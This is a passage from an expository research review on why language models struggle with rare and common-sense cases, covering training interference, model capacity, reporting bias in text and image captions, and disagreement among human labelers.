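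The theorem applies to a linear network, which computes only weighted sums, and to tasks that have no features in common. The second condition matters for common sense. If two tasks depend on the same feature, the same mathematics adds together the feature's utilities for the two tasks, so the network may learn the feature from the common task and have it available for the rare one. A rare case then needs extra capacity only for the ways it differs from common ones. Davis and Marcus's robot waiter might handle the cockroach in the glass using features learned from common cases.

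### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The theorem describes the best network, but training may not find it. Training adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples, and most batches contain few or no examples of a rare task. Updates for the common tasks can undo what the network learned from the last rare example, an effect known as interference.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single artificial neuron and two unrelated tasks, one common and one rare. An angle $\theta$ describes what the neuron responds to. At $\theta = 0$ it responds only to the common task, and a small positive angle means that it has learned a little of the rare one. Each update for the common task multiplies a small angle by about $1 - 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. With a learning rate of 0.01, 99 updates for the common task leave about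 14% of the original angle, so the neuron has lost most of what it learned about the rare task by the time the next rare example arrives.

Wider networks suffer less from this because a task that the network has already learned produces only small updates. In the simplified network, the combined update for the common tasks, $G$, satisfies

$$\|G\| \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the part of the common tasks that the network hasn't yet learned, weighted by frequency, and $\lambda_1$ is the highest utility of any common feature. If $\delta$ falls to a quarter of its value, the largest possible update halves. A wide network can make $\delta$ very small and still have room left over. A narrow one never finishes learning the common tasks, so their updates stay large and keep overwriting the rare ones.

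To test the theory, the researchers trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, which involve predicting numbers from other numbers. A few tasks were common and the rest increasingly rare. As predicted, wider networks learned more of the rare tasks, including one that made up only 0.25% of the examples. In a simpler version in which each task had a single feature, a network of width 10 learned roughly the ten most common tasks, one of width 20 the twenty most common, and so on. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 didn't help narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

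Another experiment separated the effects of interference from those of frequency. The researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied many examples of it in one batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks retained enough to improve from one to the next.

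In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) observed a more drastic form of overwriting in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When they trained models on one set of random sequences and then switched to another, the models learned the new set and forgot the old one. Putting back the earlier parameters in the layers that store individual sequences restored some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the new sequences had overwritten the old ones there.

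### Rare tasks hidden in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They added examples of two artificial tasks that the text would not otherwise have contained.

For both tasks, 100 randomly chosen tokens secretly stood for the numbers 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two tokens came before a third token that showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. For example, "pony" meant yes in "address analyze pony". In the other task, the third token stood for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. A model could get the test examples right only by working out the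 hidden numbers or something equivalent.

The examples were inserted at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned rarer tasks than the smaller ones and did better on the examples kept for testing. With about 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task per batch, size mainly affected how fast the models learned. Models of all sizes improved at the task in step with their improvement on ordinary text. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued.

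Here too, inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave worse results than inserting one in every batch, though the total was the same. The researchers also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would have improved performance on the comparison task. In the billion-parameter model the two were almost unrelated, while in the 20-million-parameter model they overlapped erratically. This is consistent with less interference in larger models.

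The OLMo experiments varied only the frequency of the tasks, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. The tasks were also artificial and had little in common with the rest of the text. But much everyday knowledge overlaps with other knowledge, so these results may overstate how much capacity a rare everyday case needs. Huang and colleagues consider their account one of several complementary explanations of why larger models learn more.

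### How many patterns fit

Random data make capacity easier to measure because a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random zeros and ones and trained transformers on them, with the frequencies of the sequences following Zipf's law. The models memorized the sequences roughly in order of frequency. The number of sequences a model eventually memorized was proportional to its number of parameters, and amounted to about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

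At 1 bit per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 10,000 of the sequences. The 10,000 most common make up 10% of the sequences but 81% of the training data, more than any other 10,000 would cover. If the model stores these, it doesn't learn the other 90,000, even though many of them appear repeatedly in training.

Estimates for factual knowledge are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 2 bits per parameter under ideal training, and measurements of up to 3.6. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter a billion-parameter model could hold about 235 million birthdays if it stored nothing else, not even the names. In practice it also has to store grammar, vocabulary and methods of reasoning. Better training methods may reduce the space these take, but they can't compress arbitrary facts below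 their information content.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that a model needed fewer presentations to memorize a sequence after it had memorized many others, which partly offsets the disadvantage of being rare. In their 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed was roughly proportional to $k^{-0.7}$, where $k$ is the sequence's frequency rank. The sequence at rank 1,000 appears 1/1,000 as often as the one at rank 1, but by this formula it needs only about 1/126 as many presentations, so the model takes about eight times as long to memorize it. In larger models, the pattern extended to rarer sequences.

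### What models learn first

Models learn ordinary text in a similar order. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, recorded a model's loss on individual tokens in particular contexts as it trained on 300 billion tokens. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stayed high for a while, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. The researchers counted a token as learned at the middle of its drop. By this measure, the model learned common tokens earlier on average than rare ones.

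Frequency wasn't the only influence. The model also learned tokens late when they appeared in computer code or when it needed a long stretch of earlier text to predict them well. Some rare tokens may therefore be learned late partly because they tend to occur in difficult contexts, and comparing averages can't separate this effect from the effect of rarity.

Rare tokens also give a model fewer opportunities to learn. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often training updates each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters a model. For 200 billion tokens of training text, its estimate is about 1,660 updates for each of the rarest tokens and 1.66 billion for each of the most common. But the second figure is the number of times a common token occurs. An embedding changes at most once per training step, and at 16,384 tokens per step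 there are only about 12 million steps. The ratio of updates between the most common and rarest tokens is therefore about 7,000 to 1, rather than a million to 1.

That difference is still large, but it applies to rare tokens, not to rare situations. A question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash consists entirely of common words, which have well-trained embeddings. The combination of words may be rare, but a count of embedding updates doesn't measure that.

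The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, also affects how quickly a model learns rare tokens. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, makes each update proportional to the slope of the loss. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which models trained with gradient descent improved little or not at all on rare tokens. Models trained with Adam, a widely used alternative that enlarges updates for parameters whose slopes have recently been small, improved on tokens of all frequencies. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, matches Adam on common items and learns rare ones considerably better.

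Part of the neglect of rare cases therefore comes from the training method rather than from the data or the model's size. But using Adam does not eliminate it. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam still underestimate rare tokens, according to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026), and Huang and colleagues' narrow networks failed to learn rare tasks even with Adam.

### Guessing the more familiar name

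These studies mostly measure whether a model has learned a rare item, and they don't show what it answers before then. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, examined this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears about three times as often in the training text they used. At regular points in training, they measured how well three things predicted a model's answers: which name was more frequent, which name came first in the question, and which country was larger.

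In models with 163 million parameters, the frequency of a country's name was at first the best predictor of which country the models chose. The models then went through a phase of choosing mainly by position in the question, and later began to use the countries' actual sizes. Choosing the more frequent name is a reasonable first guess because larger countries tend to be mentioned more, but it fails when the smaller country is mentioned more often.

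The researchers then added sentences stating the right answers to the training data, because models this small couldn't learn the task from ordinary text alone. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the models never got beyond choosing by position. At 0.1% they learned to compare sizes, and at 1% they did so and skipped the position phase. The researchers also selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, which made the frequency phase much weaker and helped the models learn the task sooner. This is good evidence that unequal frequencies cause the early guesses, although the selection may also have changed the topics of the text.

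Even late in training on text with natural frequencies, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. Chan and colleagues conclude that training reduces this bias but never eliminates it. They measured the remaining bias only in the small models, so it may be weaker or absent in larger ones.

They found the same order of phases in OLMo-2 models trained on natural text. At the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine kinds that asked for the smaller, earlier or otherwise lesser item, for which the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was evidently not just showing partial knowledge of the right answers.

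On questions about the areas of countries, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to use actual size, even after about 4 trillion tokens. Their final accuracies were 61% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The versions with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters learned the task and reached 74% and 85%. The smaller models ended up choosing mainly by position, so a model that lacks capacity doesn't always default to the most familiar answer.

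### What size does and doesn't cure

Model size seems to matter most for rare items. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models of various sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed noticeably on rare ones. The utility ranking predicts this, because even a small model has room for the most useful features.

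Enlarging a model brings diminishing returns, however. Earlier measurements cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggest that accuracy on factual questions grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points. The frequency of the subject also matters, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines it with model size in a single formula for factual recall. Huang and colleagues suggest that, for a particular task, adding examples may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

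A larger model still cannot learn a birthday that its training text never mentioned, so increasing model size does not reduce the missing mass of arbitrary facts. A larger model may also go through the same early phases as a small one, as the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 did, and leave them sooner.

Neither missing data nor limited capacity is likely to be why a large model gets penguins wrong. The model could still have failed to learn when to take into account that penguins can't fly. None of these experiments tested for that, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

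## How does what people leave unsaid distort the record?

Limited data and limited capacity would cause errors on rare cases even if text were a fair sample of the world, which it is not. People seldom state what their listeners already assume but readily mention what is surprising, so how often something appears in text can differ greatly from how often it happens. Researchers call this gap reporting bias.

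Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed the gap with counts from about a trillion words of web text. The word "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to 1.9 million, still well below the count for "murdered". "Was late" is 15 times as frequent as "was on time". Writers mention someone's eyes 18 million times and someone's spleen 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has both.

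Their figures for accidents show how large the distortion can be. In the United States in 2006, there were about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentions car crashes 1.7 million times and plane crashes 600,000 times. Per crash, plane crashes get about 18,000 times as many mentions as car crashes. This ratio is rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but no plausible correction would remove the distortion.

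A system that assumes such a record matches the world can draw strange conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme repeat Doug Lenat's story that CYC, a hand-built collection of facts, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its database were.

### Common, rare and worth mentioning

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. The philosopher Paul Grice described one of them as the maxim of quantity: speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The other is that people talk about what interests them. The frequency of something in text therefore depends on two quantities, which can be written as

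$$p_{\text{text}}(x) \propto p_{\text{world}}(x)\, r(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the chance that someone who comes across $x$ writes about it. If $r$ were the same for everything, text would be a fair sample.

Writers clearly don't mention the colour of green and yellow bananas at the same rate. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is about 4.3 times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books. If nine in ten of the bananas writers had in mind were yellow and the tenth was green, writers would have to be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one.

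Since frequency in the world and the chance of a mention can vary separately, there are four combinations:

| | People tend to mention it | People tend to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in the world** | someone's brown hair | breathing, having a spleen, being on time |
| **Rare in the world** | a murder, a plane crash | a scratch on the left upper arm |

People mention brown hair because they care what others look like, even when the color is unsurprising. Red hair still gets far more than its share of mentions, with 383,000 to brown hair's 595,000. Gordon and Van Durme use the scratch as an example of something unusual but too trivial to report.

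Models therefore learn what is typical of text, which can differ from what is typical of the world. People write disproportionately often about remarkable rare events and leave out unremarkable things, whether common or rare. This helps models learn some exceptions, such as that penguins can't fly, which people mention because it breaks a rule. But people don't usually mention that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, because nobody needs to be told. Gordon and Van Durme suspect that a whole layer of knowledge goes unstated for this reason, including the fact that a solid object can't be in two places at once.

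Studies of speakers support this explanation. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, found that people describing objects named the colour more often the less typical it was. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* compares nearly 5,000 adjective-noun pairs from everyday conversation with people's ratings of how typical each pair is. Adults, parents talking to children, and the children themselves all used adjectives mostly for atypical features ("purple carrot" rather than "orange carrot"). Parents of very young children mentioned typical features slightly more than parents of older children did.

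Text frequency is still some guide to the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites a study in which the frequency of common word pairs on the web had a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's judgements of how plausible the pairs were. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation.)

### Murder and breathing in early language models

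Counting words is a crude way to learn from text, and a language model might do better by combining evidence from many contexts. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and on GPT-2. They listed about twenty things that people do or that happen to them, and used mainly US statistics to estimate how often each occurs in a lifetime. They compared these estimates with word counts from the web and with the models' scores for completing sentences such as "The person is ...".

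Each figure below is one item's share of the total for the whole list.

| | Life | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 53% | 9.2% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Breathing | 24% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Being injured | almost 0 | 6.7% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Being murdered | almost 0 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

Both models gave breathing a larger, more realistic share than the web text does, but they exaggerated murder even more than the text. Overall, the models were further from real life than the word counts were. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2.

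Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models amplify the bias, but the table shows that the models didn't do so consistently. BERT, for example, gave being injured about a tenth of its share in web text. Reading the scores as beliefs about the world is also a problem, because log loss rewards a model for predicting text, and a perfect predictor of how people continue "The person is" would reproduce the distortion exactly. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't frequencies, but used them because researchers often treat them as a measure of plausibility.

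The models also produced both dull and sensational outcomes for everyday events. After a sentence about a man turning on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 generated one continuation in which water began to flow and another in which the man's blood sprayed everywhere. People have little reason to write about a tap that works, so accidents are probably overrepresented in text about taps.

### The colour of a banana

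Colour allows a cleaner test because people can say what colour things are. Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, which has the same bias. Paik and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They classed 198 objects as having a single typical colour (such as carrots), 208 as having a few (such as apples), and 115 as having almost any colour (such as shirts).

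The digitized books showed the expected bias. A colour word came directly before the name of a single-colour object in 5.6% of its mentions, compared with 20% for objects that can be any colour. The colour mentioned most often was correct for only 44% of the single-colour objects.

Language models did no better than these counts. The best versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT got 43%, 40% and 34% of the single-colour objects right. Their colour rankings for these objects had an average correlation of 0.63 with the rankings from the books but only 0.40 with people's. This is good evidence that the models had learned the distortion. The evidence that the distortion is greatest for single-colour objects is weaker, because the correlation with people's rankings was only slightly higher, at 0.43, for objects of any colour.

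Paik and colleagues then compared text-only models with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They trained a small network on 311 of the objects to read colours out of each model's internal representations, and tested it on other objects. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP and about 0.55 for the best text-only models. Pictures of bananas are mostly yellow, whatever the captions mention. The researchers argued from these results that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn.

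A year later, much larger text-only models had overcome most of the problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM got 53% of the single-colour objects right at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 62 billion and 81% at 540 billion. The largest GPT-3 got 82%. As PaLM grew, its answers over the whole set of objects moved closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the word counts. In the adjective study mentioned above, GPT-3 also succeeded at telling typical features from atypical ones, while two older models, word2vec and BERT, did poorly.

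Without examples in the prompt, however, the largest PaLM scored only 53%. Liu and colleagues also point out that they counted only colour words right next to the object. A large model may have learned the usual colour from longer passages that do give it, or learned that a question about "most bananas" differs from a description of one banana.

Text implies many facts that it doesn't state. Gordon and Van Durme give the examples "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which implies that dropped glasses usually do. Early models could make little use of such clues. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences like the second to a test about causes and effects, accuracy fell for four of the five models, apparently because those models gave too little weight to the word "not". Larger models may have learned to use these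 clues, which would explain how they recover facts that nobody states directly, but the colour tests don't establish that they have.

Some mistakes about colour have causes other than reporting bias. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested vision-language models with a colour-matching game. The models placed bananas and pumpkins close to where people put them on a colour chart, but placed apples, toads and axolotls all on the same blue square. People don't write much about blue apples, so some other fault must be responsible.

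### Events that nobody writes about

Colour is a simple property. Cases that are both rare and unremarkable are harder to test, because an event that never appears in text may be impossible or may just be something nobody would bother to report.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias affects the distinction between likely and unlikely events differently from the distinction between possible and impossible ones. Newsworthy unlikely events are common in text, which would make them hard for a model to distinguish from likely ones. Impossible events are almost absent from text, so the model correctly gives them low probabilities.

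*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests cases in which that shortcut fails. Six of its models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, gave a typical event a higher probability than an impossible one described in unrelated words in at least 95% of pairs. But when the possible event was atypical and unrelated to its context, and the impossible one used related words, they gave the possible event the higher probability in only 23% to 36% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The smallest of the six did best. The models apparently relied on which words go together. These results don't isolate reporting bias, because unrelated words would be improbable in text anyway. The models are also small by current standards.

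### What captions leave out

Images helped with colour, but a model that learns from images and captions is still limited by what the captions mention. Someone posting a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined four things that captions tend to omit: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. None of these is rare in the world. Most pictures with a cat and a dog have one to the left of the other, but people tend not to mention this in a caption because doing so would suggest that it mattered.

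The researchers searched for words such as "left of" and "not" in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of captions.

Next, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, which varied in size and amount of training data. The models had to choose the right caption for a picture. The five models whose scores they list got between 26% and 31% of the spatial questions right, when guessing would give 25%, and the best score came from one of the smallest. None of the five got more than 59% of the questions about time right, when guessing would give 50%. More computation helped with counting, but they estimate that matching people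 would take several orders of magnitude more.

The models scored 12% to 13% on negation, about half the 25% expected from guessing. Each question offered four captions of the form "a photo of a [thing] that is not [attribute]". Three of the attributes did apply to the thing in the picture, so those captions were wrong, and a model that ignores "not" tends to choose one of them.

Adding captions translated from other languages made a small model worse on three of the four tests and slightly better on the fourth, negation, where it still scored below chance. The omissions therefore don't seem to be specific to English.

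This is strong evidence that more captions of the same kind don't help models of this kind, but weaker evidence that reporting bias alone is the cause, because the training method also contributes. OpenCLIP learns by picking out an image's caption from a batch, and the main objects are usually enough for that. Kamath and colleagues note that such a model can ignore words like "left of" even when captions include them. Models that generate text did much better. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, got 98% of the spatial questions right, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, got 98% on space, 97% on time, 88% on counting and 65% on negation. Their developers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether they added the missing information on purpose.

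The captions show why colour was the easier problem. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model that has learned "black" and "horse" separately can combine them. But scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" look little alike, so a model needs far more examples to learn what "before" means.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether people omit these things by choice, by giving different instructions to people captioning the same 100 photos. Under the instructions for COCO, a widely used set of captioned images, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 a relation in time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Adding a 50-word minimum to the COCO instructions made counts and spatial relations about twice as common, but none of the 50 captions collected this way contained a negation or a relation in time.

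Captions written by a model have similar gaps. GPT-4 produced much of the training data for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, under instructions that asked for counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 1.4% of LLaVA-1.5's training data expresses a negation and 0.6% a relation in time. Many of the spatial descriptions were also wrong, with left and right swapped.

Supplying the missing information helps a little, even late in training. The researchers gave a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 about 26,000 further examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When only the usual 7% of the same number of examples involved counting, the score rose to 50.7%. The extra counting examples came from a different collection, so the higher proportion may not explain the whole difference.

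## How does disagreement among people make rare cases harder to learn?

Even when people write about an unusual case, they may disagree about it. A model can then have enough data and capacity but no consistent answer to learn. This matters most when people supply the answers directly, such as by sorting pictures into categories, marking the better of two responses or writing the answer key for a test.

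Some disagreement comes from slips of attention. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates these errors from human label variation, in which people give different answers that are all plausible. This variation can arise because the case is ambiguous, because people see it differently, or because more than one answer is correct.

### Chairs, cucumbers and bookends

People mostly agree about typical cases. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 things belonged to a certain category, then asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and their answers stayed the same. On items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. So the disagreement can't all be explained by each student having a different but fixed definition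 of furniture.

Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) used 482 of the items to test how well these ratings predicted the share of students who accepted an item as a member. After a correction for differences between categories, typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation. Nearly everyone accepted the most typical items and rejected the least typical ones, so disagreement was greatest in between. For 324 of the items, between 5% and 95% of the answers were yes. That number is large because of the items the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often people come across borderline objects.

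Hampton argues that people judge whether something belongs to a category by its overall similarity to an idealized member, and that they have no firm memory of where the category's boundary lies. This causes no trouble in ordinary cases because the relevant features occur together. An animal with zebra parents also looks and behaves like a zebra. In one of his earlier experiments, people read about the offspring of two zebras that had been on a special diet and now looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third of them said it was really a zebra. Neither people nor models can learn from ordinary cases whether parentage or appearance matters more, because the two almost never conflict.

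### Does the second sentence follow?

Researchers have studied disagreement in most detail with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They usually collect a few judgements for each pair and treat the majority answer as correct.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether the minority answers are just noise. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing collections to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had an average of 39 judgements for each of 496 pairs. If a pair had one right answer and the variation were noise, its judgements should form a single cluster around that answer. The researchers set aside ten judgements per pair, fitted both a single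 cluster and several clusters to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten.

For most pairs, the judgements formed one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one. The extra clusters generally helped to predict the judgements set aside, whereas random mistakes wouldn't produce a second cluster that reappears among other raters. In one case, people were divided over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

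*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 judgements per item. Its 3,113 items come from two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, and were chosen because only three of the five original annotators had agreed with the official answer. The new majority overturned that answer for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Because the selection was limited to contested items, these reversals amount to only about 4% and 5% of the full sets.

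One of the overturned answers was about a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators said it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said this might or might not be true. The first answer is a reasonable default, because people wearing headphones are usually listening to something. The new annotators were asked for statements that were "definitely correct", which may have made them less willing to rely on that default. On other items, annotators stayed divided even when more of them answered. Exactly half thought that a person gliding with a huge parachute was "falling to safety".

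The accuracy of the language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, fell from about 90% on the items people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1, a much larger open model. They examined 40 of its errors on MNLI, and all of them involved some ambiguity or room for interpretation.

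### Does more detail settle the matter?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they had more context. They presented the same inference as two single words, as two sentences, or as a paragraph followed by a sentence, and the variance of the judgements rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. For example, people who saw only the words agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most thought the passage ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group thought it left the question open.

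Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people with little information fall back on the same conventional default, and that extra detail gives them more to interpret differently. This matters for rare cases because each added detail makes a case more specific and therefore less common. But longer texts also take more effort to read, which could increase the variance by itself. A second measure, of separate clusters of opinion, rose from words to sentences but not significantly from sentences to paragraphs.

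Other experiments found no overall effect. Hampton describes a study in which he and a colleague gave people an elaborate scenario for each borderline item, which left disagreement unchanged. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the same five people judged each of 225 statements against a caption and later against the photo it described. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

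Riedler and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was about 5.4 when all five people gave the same answer and still about 4.7 when they split three to two, so most people on both sides of a split evidently weren't guessing.

### How much common sense do people share?

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, examined how much people agree about everyday knowledge. They collected 4,407 claims and had 2,046 people rate 50 each, saying whether they agreed with the claim and whether they thought most others would. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*, a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, reports that people agreed most about plain facts about the physical world, and that race and political leaning made little difference.

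Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all accepted the same set of claims. Most of these groups either were small or agreed on few claims, so a large population appears to share only a small body of common sense. But each person had rated only about 1% of the claims, and the researchers used a model to predict the remaining answers. The result depends on those predictions and on the choice of claims, which included many aphorisms and opinions.

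Nguyen, Watts and Whiting compared people with language models on the same claims in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026). They scored each person and each of 35 models on how often they agreed with the human majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view. Twenty-five models scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of people. Many models were small or several years old. Larger models within a family tended to do better, but some well-known commercial models scored below much smaller open ones.

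The score treats the majority answer as correct, even when the majority is narrow. Twelve of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". If the population were evenly divided, about a third of random samples of 21 people would include at least 12 who agreed. A model that rejects this claim loses credit, although nearly half of the people asked also rejected it.

The researchers also scored each claim by how widely people shared it, and calculated corresponding scores from the models' probabilities. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the people. This comparison understates the models' shortfall. Each half had only about a dozen ratings per claim, so chance lowered the correlation between them, whereas the models' scores were compared with the full sample. By a standard correction for sample size,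 a model that predicted exactly how widely people share each claim would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the full sample's scores.

### How a majority vote goes wrong

Suppose that a share $a$ of people would give the right answer about a case, that the rest would all give the same wrong one, and that $n$ people vote independently, where $n$ is odd. The probability that the vote produces the wrong label is

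$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}(1-a)^k a^{\,n-k}.$$

If 90% of people agree on the answer and three of them vote, the chance that the majority vote gives the minority answer is $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$, or about 3%. With 60% agreement, it is about 35%, only slightly better than the 40% risk of asking one person. Reducing it to 3% would take about 90 votes. The usual three to five votes per example are therefore enough for clear cases but far too few for contested ones.

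A narrow result is less reliable still. If a vote of five happens to split three to two, the probability that the minority view won is

$$\frac{(1-a)^3a^2}{(1-a)^3a^2 + a^3(1-a)^2} = 1-a .$$

This formula predicts the reversal rates in ChaosNLI, 25% and 32%, if on average about 75% and 68% of people agreed on the items concerned. This is only a rough check, because the real items had three possible answers and the new annotators worked under different instructions. Even 100 votes weren't always enough to establish the majority answer. When Nie and colleagues asked another 100 people about a sample of the items, the majority changed for 6% of those from SNLI and 14% of those from MNLI.

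Unreliable labels also make tests less informative about contested cases. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the largest Llama 3.1 matched 64% of the original labels and the second group of 100 people matched 66%. Against the labels based on 100 judgements, the model scored 70% and the people 86%, so the original labels had hidden most of the gap.

### Why scarcity makes it worse

A wrong label does little damage if the training data contains many other examples of the same kind. Suppose that three people label each example, and that a model learns whichever label most examples of that kind have. The chance that it learns the wrong answer is then:

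| Training examples of this kind | 90% of people agree | 60% of people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 11 | almost 0 | 15% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 0.1% |

With 101 examples of a kind of case, the model almost always learns the right answer, even if only 60% of people agree on it. With 90% agreement, a single example is usually enough. The risk of learning the wrong answer is high only when there are few examples and many people disagree.

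It may be even harder for such an example to overcome a default. Suppose that 95% of unfamiliar birds fly, and the data contains one example of a new species with the label "doesn't fly". If 3% of labels are wrong, whichever answer is right, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the bird really is flightless as

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.97}{0.05 \times 0.97 + 0.95 \times 0.03} \approx 0.63 .$$

It makes sense to believe the label when labels are rarely wrong. But if 35% of labels are wrong, the same calculation gives about a 9% chance that the bird doesn't fly, so the better guess is still that it flies. "Doesn't fly" would become the better guess only after five examples of the species, all with that label. People rarely disagree this much about whether a bird flies, but the arithmetic applies to any default. A model that makes the best use of unreliable labels will need more contrary examples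 to abandon a default than one with reliable labels.

### When the majority isn't right

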